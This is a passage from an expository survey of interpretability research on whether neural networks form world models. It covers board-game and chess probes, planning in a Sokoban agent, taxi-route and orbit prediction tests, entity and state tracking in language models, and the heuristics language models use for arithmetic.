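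The model is less reliable when it continues from its own moves. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by choosing moves at random according to its predicted probabilities, and 885 were legal throughout. This works out at roughly one illegal move in 500, compared with one in 10,000 when Li and colleagues tested only the model's top prediction in real games. Most of the difference probably comes from sampling, which occasionally picks a move that the model assigned a very low probability.

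Next, the researchers inserted illegal moves into games and looked for signs of them in the activations. They distinguished moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. A linear probe told legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. A probe trained to identify the type of violation as well was 77.6% accurate, against 25% for guessing.

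They also tried a method that needs no examples of illegal moves, measuring how far the activations in layer 5 moved from one turn to the next and comparing this with the usual distance at that point in a legal game. Around an illegal move, the distances tended to be shorter than usual before returning to normal. A detector based on this pattern gave a randomly chosen illegal move a higher score than a legal one about 68% of the time. This rose to about 75% when they first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few components from a large set. Many legal moves still looked like violations, so the detector isn't yet reliable enough to use on its own.

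These results don't show that the model contains a statement of the rules. The rules are the same in every game, so, as with the chess program's rule about its queen, a probe has no variation to detect. The probes detect whether a particular move broke the rules. Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether changing this signal would change the model's play. A model trained only on legal games would not have needed a state for "the last move was illegal", so the signal might be a side effect of feeding it a move that doesn't fit the board.

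## Chess, box-pushing puzzles, taxi routes and orbits

The board inside Othello-GPT is a record of the current state of a game. People also use "world model" to mean predictions of future states, or a single coherent set of rules for how each state leads to the next. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a commuter may know exactly where she is and how to get home, but have no mental map to help her get around a closed road.

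### A chess board from text alone

Li and colleagues' Othello model trained on human games may have had a less readable board because it had too little data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained similar models on 16 million human chess games, more than a hundred times as many games as the Othello model had. Each model receives a game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character.

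The larger model, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. Linear probes identified which of 13 possible states each square was in with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained copy. So training on human games doesn't prevent a model from encoding the board, at least in chess, which makes that explanation more likely.

To test whether the model uses this board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it. In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. This edit raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The share was low before the edit mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece.

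An edit that just discouraged the model from moving that piece would also raise this figure. But only 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only with the piece gone. The model might move its queen to the deleted pawn's square, for example. The edits weren't perfectly clean, and in one case the probe's readings of the other pawns also became fainter.

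The model also encodes the players' skill, which the board doesn't show. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained copy of the model. Estimating skill should help the model predict a player's next move, since weak and strong players often choose different moves in the same position.

Karvonen then subtracted the model's average activations in games between weak players from those in games between strong players, and added the difference to its activations as it played. Against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, this raised the model's win rate from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games, and from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The probe classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as low-skilled, so the unedited model was probably predicting the moves of weak players,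 and its win rate understated how well it could play.

### Moves that have not happened yet

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It receives the current board and outputs a probability for each legal move in a single pass, which is enough for a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. Because the input already contains the current board, the researchers could focus on whether the network represents future moves.

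The study used about 22,500 chess puzzles, chosen from 900,000, that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move. If Leela chooses the knight move by looking ahead, its activations for the h4 square should affect that choice.

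They tested this by activation patching, replacing Leela's activations with those from a slightly altered position, one square and one layer at a time. To exclude alterations with obvious consequences, they used ones that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the third move's landing square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

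Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, removing this single connection reduced the log odds by over 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe given the first move's landing square identified the third move's with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

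Learned patterns could explain some of these results. Suppose the network had a rule that a knight sacrifice on g6 is good whenever a rook can reach h4 and the enemy king is on the h-file. Damaging the activations for h4 would disrupt this rule, and a probe could predict the rook's move by detecting that the rule was active. The network would apply the rule without computing what the rook would do after reaching h4.

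If the network looks ahead, it should work out the consequences of the later move, including in combinations it has not seen. Replacing its internal representation of the later move with that of a different move should also make the network prefer a first move that prepares for the new one.

There is good evidence that the network works out consequences. Some of Leela's attention heads connect squares that a rook could move between, and others do this for knights and bishops. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, except to the piece's starting square. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The piece hasn't reached the landing square yet, so Leela seems to use the same heads for where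 a piece is now and where it might be later.

The evidence that the later move guides the first is weaker, because these interventions damage Leela's choice without steering it towards another good plan. The effects were also smaller when the first two moves landed on different squares. Selecting hard puzzles had raised the share where they land on the same square from 47% to 83%, mostly because of sacrifices, so part of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices.

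Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, though its look-ahead depends strongly on the position.

### Plans for pushing boxes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, steered an agent towards a different plan. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull the boxes, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. The agent is "model-free", meaning it has no built-in component for predicting how the puzzle will change. It carries an internal state from one step to the next and updates that state three times per step.

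The researchers trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe received just the 32 activations at the square's position in one layer. Both did far better than probes that received the puzzle itself. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

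The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction of travel to the start of the long route. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route:

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
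|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets, but the probe directions did much better, especially in the last layer. The agent also had to complete the whole detour and solve the level, and general damage would be a poor explanation for that.

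Extra time improves the plans too. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes became better at predicting its later behaviour, although the puzzle hadn't changed. A fixed response to the layout wouldn't need the extra time. During training, extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the same stage as the probes began to work well.

Bush and colleagues define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is the weakest part of their case, because it consists mainly of examples in which the probe readings first show an impossible route and then a better one. The probes also cover only what the agent is going to do, so they don't show that it could predict the result of every possible push, as a complete predictor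 of the environment would.

### Directions without a consistent map

A model can have a record of the present or a plan and still make predictions that don't all fit one set of rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this with taxi journeys in Manhattan. They trained transformers without a map, using lists that gave a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". Some models learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and others from random walks through the streets.

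The models' next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route on 97% of new journeys. But legal next moves can be very weak evidence of an internal representation. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, where the only illegal move is to play in a full column. A program that has no information about the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

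A classic result in the theory of formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, suggests a better test. If two states of a rule-governed system really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues therefore used two tests of longer sequences:

- **Compression.** Two different routes reach the same intersection, with the same destination. Any continuation that the model accepts after one route, it should also accept after the other. The researchers sampled 30 continuations, and a single mismatch counted as a failure.
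- **Distinction.** Two routes lead to different states. Recall is the share of the real differences in legal continuations that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

A perfect score on each test is 1:

| Training data | Location read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
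| Shortest routes with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. Their program added a false street only when real ones could not account for a route. Even for the random-walk model, the map included streets labelled north-west that headed east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the model's own error rate, the map came out much closer to the real one, so occasional slips alone do not explain the model's mistakes.

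They then forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. These are the percentages of journeys that the models completed with valid directions when the replacements were random:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
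| Trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The random-walk model therefore handled most detours well, even though its map included impossible streets. An incoherent map doesn't always lead to failure. The training data also matter a great deal, because a set of only shortest routes contains no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn.

The same tests gave similar results for Li and colleagues' two Othello models. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and completed only 5% of games legally when 10% of its moves were replaced at random. This agrees with the earlier probe results.

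However, the tests count a move as accepted only if the model gives it more than a 1% chance, and a model may give a legal move less than that because it is unlikely. Two sequences of chess moves that reach the same position can suggest players of different strength, so it would make sense for Karvonen's model to predict different moves after them. It could therefore fail the compression test even if it represented the board perfectly. This explanation is less plausible for a model trained on random walks. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) extends these tests with adversarial sequences and uses no such probability threshold.

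### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model might also have learned rules that it can apply only to its original task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this with what they call an inductive-bias probe, although it doesn't read activations. They train a model further on a small set of examples where the answer depends only on the state of the world, then see how it extends the pattern to new cases. If the model has learned to treat the world in terms of those states, its new answers should depend on them too.

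They trained a transformer on ten million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which ignores the distance altogether. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

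Not knowing the masses doesn't seem to explain why the model's formula was wrong. A planet's positions reveal very little about its own mass, because a light planet and a somewhat heavier one follow practically the same orbit. But Vafa and colleagues gave the model two correct forces for each test orbit, which should have let it work out the effect of the masses. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong. In another test, they rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the masses didn't matter, and the model still predicted the rescaled forces poorly.

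This is good evidence that the model doesn't readily extend what it has learned to forces, but predicting orbits doesn't require representing force. Johannes Kepler predicted planetary positions very accurately from the shapes of their orbits, before Newton explained those shapes with gravity. The model may have found a similar shortcut, just as a fielder can get to where a ball will land without predicting the spot.

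### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues applied the same method to Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model on 100 examples, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. They measured how consistently the model gave the same answer for different move orders that lead to the same board, and how often it gave different answers for different boards. Scores run from 0, for an uninformative model, to 1. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A transformer with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

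The trained model was more likely to mistakenly treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for others. Vafa and colleagues also trained another kind of network to output the whole board, and it often produced a wrong board that allowed the right legal moves. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that a model encodes discs less accurately when they don't affect the next move.

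But random labels are an odd test of whether a model represents the board. A network that encodes each disc separately will naturally give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc, and this counts against it when the labels are random. Boards with the same legal moves may also be similar in other ways, which could explain part of the gap.

Earlier training helped a lot on more natural tasks. The transformer was 95.6% accurate at identifying whether black or white had more discs on the board with the earlier training, and 75.4% accurate without it. Vafa and colleagues found that models with better scores on their measures tended to do better on such tasks, so the measures capture something useful. But the low scores don't show that the model has no internal representation of the board.

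### What behavioural tests can miss

Vafa and colleagues prefer to test behaviour partly because the internals of large models are hard to understand. Their inductive-bias probe also depends only on whether two states are the same, so a poor choice of labels can't make it fail, as happened with the first linear probes of Othello-GPT.

Conversely, a model can have a world model that a behavioural test does not reveal. Karvonen's chess model played far below its ability after random openings until he changed its activations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that Leela "forgets", and concludes that look-ahead still operates but learned preferences override it. Someone who saw only Leela's wrong answers might conclude that it had not looked ahead.

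The probe on the taxi models read the current intersection at least 91% of the time, compared with 10% on an untrained transformer, so the models had clearly learned to encode their location. But the streets, like the rules of Othello, never vary, so a probe for the current intersection can't show whether the models' version of them is consistent. Comparing many continuations tests that more directly, much as Richens and colleagues recovered facts about an environment from an agent's choices. The objection therefore counts against the conclusion that the taxi models have no record of where they are, but it gives little support to the claim that they have a coherent map.

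Running the location probe during a detour would reveal more about why the models fail. If the probe still gave the right intersection when the model chose a street that doesn't exist, the model would probably have kept track of its location but lack reliable information about the streets there. If the probe's reading went wrong first, the model would have lost track of its location. A researcher could then correct the encoded location and see whether the next turns became legal, which would also test whether the model uses what the probe reads.

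## How language models keep track of objects and states

Othello-GPT has to predict a move at every turn, and the taxi models have to predict a direction at every intersection, so an up-to-date record is always useful to them. A language model reading a story may not need to know where something is until many sentences later, if at all. Suppose it reads this:

> The key is in the red box, the coin is in the blue box and the ring is in the green box. Anna swaps the contents of the red and blue boxes. Ben swaps the contents of the blue and green boxes. Where is the key?

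The key goes from the red box to the blue one and then to the green one. The sentences about the swaps don't mention the key, so the model can't just copy the answer from a sentence that does.

The model may update a stored state as it reads, so that after Anna's swap some activations already indicate that the key is in the blue box. It may instead store each fact as it comes and trace the key only when it reaches the question. Or it might use a surface cue, such as naming the last box mentioned. That gives the right answer here, but it would wrongly give "green" if Anna had done nothing and the key were still in the red box.

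Suppose a researcher applies a linear probe for the key's location at the end of Anna's sentence. If the model updates a stored state, the probe should read "blue". If the model works out the location only when it reaches the question, the probe should find at most that the key started in the red box and that someone swapped the red and blue boxes. If the model only tracks the last box mentioned, the probe will also read "blue", but for the wrong reason. Changing the phrase to "the blue and red boxes" would reveal this, because the probe would then read "red" even though the swap is the same.

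A stronger probe could compute the right answer itself in all three cases. For example, in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, Liu (2026) ran synthetic stories about people carrying objects between rooms through the language model Qwen2.5-7B and tried to read each object's location after every sentence. A linear probe was right 42.0% of the time. A decoder that kept its own record from one sentence to the next, and had a built-in rule that carried objects move with their carriers, was right 98.1% of the time. But the decoder was tracking the objects itself, because it was still right 98.5% of the time when Liu gave it only the vectors for the current sentence's words, before any layer had processed them.

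### Waiting for the question

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested language models on texts in which someone puts objects into seven boxes, takes them out or moves them. Each text ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at that last word could tell whether an object was in the named box with nearly 90% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). Probes trained to identify which box each object was in were less than 30% accurate for objects the text had mentioned (guessing would give about 12%). The researchers also couldn't read the boxes' updated contents from the model's activations at the sentences describing the changes.

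Tang and colleagues found no sign that the model replays the changes at the last word, one layer after another. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but no such order appeared. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it reaches the question.

Failed linear probes are weak evidence on their own, as the black and white labels in Othello-GPT showed, but interventions on other models support the same conclusion. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and then someone swaps the contents of R and S. If Gemma-2-9B updated the contents straight after the swap, copying activations from that point in a different text should carry over that text's whole new arrangement. But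 copying them affected only the answer about one box. Copying activations from just before the answer had a stronger effect, whichever box the question was about.

Information about the sock also reached the answer directly from the sentence that first mentioned it, not through Box R. So the model seems to keep the original facts unchanged and use the swap to change which one it looks up. Most of this computation happens in a small set of attention heads. When Oh and Demberg kept only 38 of the model's 672 heads, it still chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

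The mechanism for removing an object is cruder. Tang and colleagues found that a sentence like "Remove the jar from Box 2" leaves a kind of tag on the word "jar", which makes the model less likely to name the jar later, whichever box the question is about. In the standard test, no object is in two boxes at once, so this shortcut never causes a mistake.

The researchers predicted where the models would fail. They described putting a pill in each of two boxes and then removing one pill. When asked about the other box, CodeLlama-13B left out its pill 56% of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B 27% of the time. Erasing the tag in the single layer where this worked best restored the missing pill to the answer in about three-quarters of these failures. This is good evidence that the tag caused them, which rerunning the standard test would not have revealed.

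### Pointers and addresses

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail how a model can store facts and look them up. In one of the paper's stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

They call the mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label. One copy, the address, sits next to some useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later position. Attention at the later position finds the address that matches its pointer and fetches the payload. In Llama-3-70B, the steps are roughly these:

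1. The model labels the characters, objects and drinks by their order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
2. At the word "coffee", the model collects the labels of Carla and the cup, which serve as an address. The payload is the label "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last position as pointers.
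4. Attention matches the pointers to the address and fetches "second drink".
5. That label now serves as a pointer itself. Attention uses it to find the second drink and fetches the word "coffee".

To test the last two steps, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, so that the right answer was the first drink, tea. They then copied the activations at the last position from this story into the original run. When they did this at layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea". When they did it at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which wasn't the right answer to either story. This makes sense if those layers contain "first drink" but not yet the name of any drink. It's the same kind of evidence as a swap in the lamp network that produces an answer neither run gave.

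A probe for the word "coffee" at the last position in those layers might therefore find nothing, even though the model's answer was already determined. A probe for whether the answer was the first or second drink would be much more likely to work.

In other versions, the story states whether one character can see the other. If Carla can see Bob, she should believe that the bottle contains beer. Otherwise, the right answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues copied activations from a story where the character could see into one where she couldn't. In layers 10 to 23, copying only the activations at the sentence about who sees whom changed the answer. After layer 31, copying only those at the question and answer positions did so. In the layers between, neither worked alone, but copying both did. Their explanation is that the pointer and the address were in different places in those layers,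 so replacing only one left them mismatched.

Prakash and colleagues point out that storing facts this way suits a language model because it processes the story before it sees the question. It can label each fact once instead of working out the answer to every possible question.

### Two ways to follow the same swaps

A long series of swaps is harder to handle by looking up one or two facts, because where each swap moves an object depends on all the earlier swaps. Updating a stored state after every swap is also hard. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that a transformer doing this would run out of layers, just as Othello-GPT would if it updated its board after every move.

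Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to output the full arrangement after every step. Two more swaps in the story of the key show what they learned:

| Swap | Red box | Blue box | Green box | Swaps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Key | Coin | Ring | Even |
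| Red and blue | Coin | Key | Ring | Odd |
| Blue and green | Coin | Ring | Key | Even |
| Red and blue | Ring | Coin | Key | Odd |
| Blue and green | Ring | Key | Coin | Even |

Some models combine neighbouring steps. The first two swaps together move the contents of the red box to the green one, green to blue, and blue to red. The last two swaps do the same. Applying this combined move twice takes the key from red to green and then to blue. Each layer can double the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. Such a model doesn't use the arrangement after three swaps to calculate the final one, although it outputs that arrangement separately at the third position.

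Other models begin with a shortcut, working out whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which is called its parity. A transformer can compute parity for a whole sequence in a few layers because the order of the swaps doesn't matter. Parity narrows the six possible arrangements of three objects to three. An even number of swaps can lead only to the starting arrangement or those in the third and fifth rows of the table, and an odd number can lead only to the other three. The models then choose among the remaining arrangements by combining steps.

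To tell the procedures apart, Li, Guo and Andreas used probes and a form of activation patching. They changed the first step of a sequence, which changed the final arrangement. Then, in one layer, they restored the original activations from the start of the sequence up to some position. If this brought back the original answer, the information about the first step had not yet moved beyond that position. Each procedure should leave a different pattern:

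| Procedure | Probe for the arrangement | Probe for parity | Restoring the start of the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update once per layer | Covers one more step in each layer | Improves equally slowly, if it works | The stretch needed grows by one step per layer |
| Combine neighbours | Covers about twice as many steps in each layer | Works no earlier than the arrangement probe, if at all | The stretch needed doubles in each layer |
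| Parity first, then combine | Covers about twice as many steps in each layer | Works from an early layer | A middle range recovers everything except the parity |

In the last row, the researchers restore the start of the sequence after the parity has moved to the end. If the changed first step altered the parity, the model will then give one of the three arrangements with the wrong parity.

Each trained model matched one of the last two rows. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign of updating once per layer, though they caution that a matching pattern doesn't prove that a model uses exactly that procedure. Sometimes two models used different procedures even though they differed only in the order of their training data. First training a model to predict parity pushed it towards the parity shortcut.

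Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences about as long as those in training. As sequences got longer, the models without the shortcut generally stayed accurate for longer, while those with it kept getting the parity right after they had begun to get the arrangement wrong. So the two kinds behave alike at about the training length, but by Yetman's conditions only one of them seems to represent parity. Even if a model tracked the arrangement perfectly, we couldn't tell from its behaviour alone which variables it used to do so.

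These results differ from those on boxes, where the models didn't work through the changes in successive layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is because their texts name the objects being moved, so a model can retrieve them from earlier in the text. The permutation models also had to output the arrangement at every step, which amounts to answering a question each time.

### A shortcut that survives training

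Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a small transformer through training to see when it began to track variables. Each program it was trained on has 16 assignments and a query. In a program with the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, the answer to a query for z is 8. Such chains can have up to four steps, and the program's other assignments are distractors.

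For the first 800 training steps, the model was right about 12% of the time, having learned only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had learned to give the number on the first line of the program, or sometimes the second. This strategy often works because long chains tend to start near the top. When the answer was on the first line, the model got over 90% of programs right. Later in training its accuracy rose sharply again, and it finished above 99.9%.

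The researchers traced what had changed by replacing the starting number in a program, such as the 8, and copying activations from the altered run. At first, the number went directly from the top of the program to the final position within the first two layers. Later, a second route developed in which the number moved along the chain in layers 6 to 9, from the 8 to the b in q = b and then to the q in z = q, and reached the query by layer 10. The signal was much weaker at the third and fourth steps of a chain, so this explanation is less complete for long chains.

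The line q = b comes before the query, so the model must work out the value of q before it has any sign that the value will be needed. A probe partway through one of these programs could find an up-to-date value, but the probes on the box stories did not find one.

Wu, Geiger and Millière also found small parts of the activations that encoded numbers and variable names. Swapping these parts between programs changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names.

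But the model kept using its first-line shortcut. At the end of training, when the answer was on the first line, copying the activations at the final position in layer 2 still changed the model's answer more than 80% of the time. The trained model therefore gets some programs right by following the chain and others mostly by using a rule about line numbers. A researcher who tested it only on programs with the answer on the first line would see excellent performance and might find little evidence that it follows the chain.

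### Newer models and written steps

Behavioural tests of newer models have had mixed results. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that large enough language models keep track of things in naturalistic stories more accurately than people do. But *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) finds that frontier models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do well only when a program simply gives a variable a new value. When the new value depends on the old one or on another variable, accuracy falls as the sequence gets longer, and it drops almost to zero on the hardest problems.

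Language models keep track of states much better when they can write out intermediate steps. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on tracking three people's scores through three to seven changes. The models were right 31.7% of the time when they could reply only with a number, and 88.0% when they could write down their steps. Some of the failures without written steps were formatting errors. GPT-5.2 got 56 of the 60 problems right without written steps, but only 21 of 140 when there were ten or more changes.

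When a model writes down each score, attention can later look up the updated state in the text. Without written steps, a correct final score is little evidence of how the model got it. Hou and colleagues point out that the model might have kept a running score or worked everything out at the end.

A model may sometimes have no state to find before it is asked a question. Mozer and colleagues asked a fast version of Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to reply "higher" or "lower" to guesses. It replied "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which no number fits. A model could play this game perfectly without choosing a number, as long as its replies left at least one possibility open. In that case, its activations would contain no secret number for a researcher to find.

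This affects how to monitor a model that is reading a long document. A probe on the document may miss facts that the model would easily work out if asked. One solution is to add a question to a copy of the text so far and probe the model after the question. The result would show what the model can work out from what it has read, but not whether it had already worked it out before the question or was using the answer for anything else.

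## Right sums from many partial rules

Most people learn to add whole numbers by working through the columns from right to left and carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches ten. This single procedure works for numbers of any length. A language model might use it, or it might memorise answers or combine many rules that each narrow the answer down. Arithmetic is a good place to tell these possibilities apart because researchers can test a model on every problem in a range and know the right answer to each.

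### What the neurons respond to

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama-3-8B treats any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer at once.

The researchers used activation patching on one component at a time to find the parts that matter. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feedforward layers work out the answer from about layer 16 onwards. Keeping only the important components and holding the rest at their average activity recovered 96% of the right answer's normal score. In each of the later feedforward layers, 200 neurons (about 1.5% of the layer) were enough.

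They then plotted how active each neuron was for different pairs of numbers. Most of the patterns were simple:

- **Ranges.** One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180.
- **Remainders.** Another responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.
- **Digit patterns.** Another responds to sums whose middle digit is 6.
- **Identical numbers.** Another is active when a number is subtracted from itself, and raises the score of the answer 0.

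Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. The test was fairly lenient, since a match required only 60% overlap between the problems that activated the neuron most and the problems the rule covered.

The interventions are better evidence. Switching off every neuron for one rule reduced accuracy on problems where that rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems generally fell by less. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem did much more damage than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply. So the rules matter, but the model can often get the right answer without any one of them.

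The problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons than the ones it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly lower.

### Adding 36 and 59 by vote

Here are four invented rules for 36 + 59. Each gives one vote to every answer it allows:

1. The first number is between 35 and 39 and the second is between 55 and 59, so the sum is between 90 and 98.
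2. The numbers leave remainders of 1 and 4 when divided by 5, so the sum is a multiple of 5.
3. One number is even and the other is odd, so the sum is odd.
4. The second number is about 60, so the sum is 96.

| Answer | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **95** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **3** |
| 96 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
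| 97 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 105 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No other number gets three votes. No single rule is enough to find the answer, and the fourth is wrong, but 95 still gets the most votes. Without the third rule, 95 would tie with 90 and 96, which are both even.

None of these rules calculates a carry either. Rule 1 applies only when both units digits are at least 5, which always produces a carry, and the rule's range of answers already allows for it. In Cummins's terms, the carry is inexplicit information.

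### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give what looks like a very different explanation. They found that three language models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied, encode a number as a position on several circles and along a line, a shape they call a generalised helix. One full turn of a circle takes 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle:

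| Steps in a full turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The largest circle would be enough for sums below 100 if the model could read it perfectly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could turn 95 into 96. On the smallest circle, the same two numbers are on opposite sides.

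To test whether GPT-J, one of the three models, uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the activations for the first number and put the fitted version into a run on a different sum. In the best layer, the score of the answer this should produce rose by 7.21. It rose by 8.34 with the real activations and by 6.13 with a standard summary that had as many components as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. This control matters because periodic patterns are common. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds them in many kinds of network and even in simple word vectors, but a linear classifier can read the remainder from only some of them.

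The circles and the votes can describe the same mechanism at different levels. Suppose the model scores each possible answer k by how close it is to the total on every circle:

score(k) = Σ cos(360° × (k − a − b)/T), added over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

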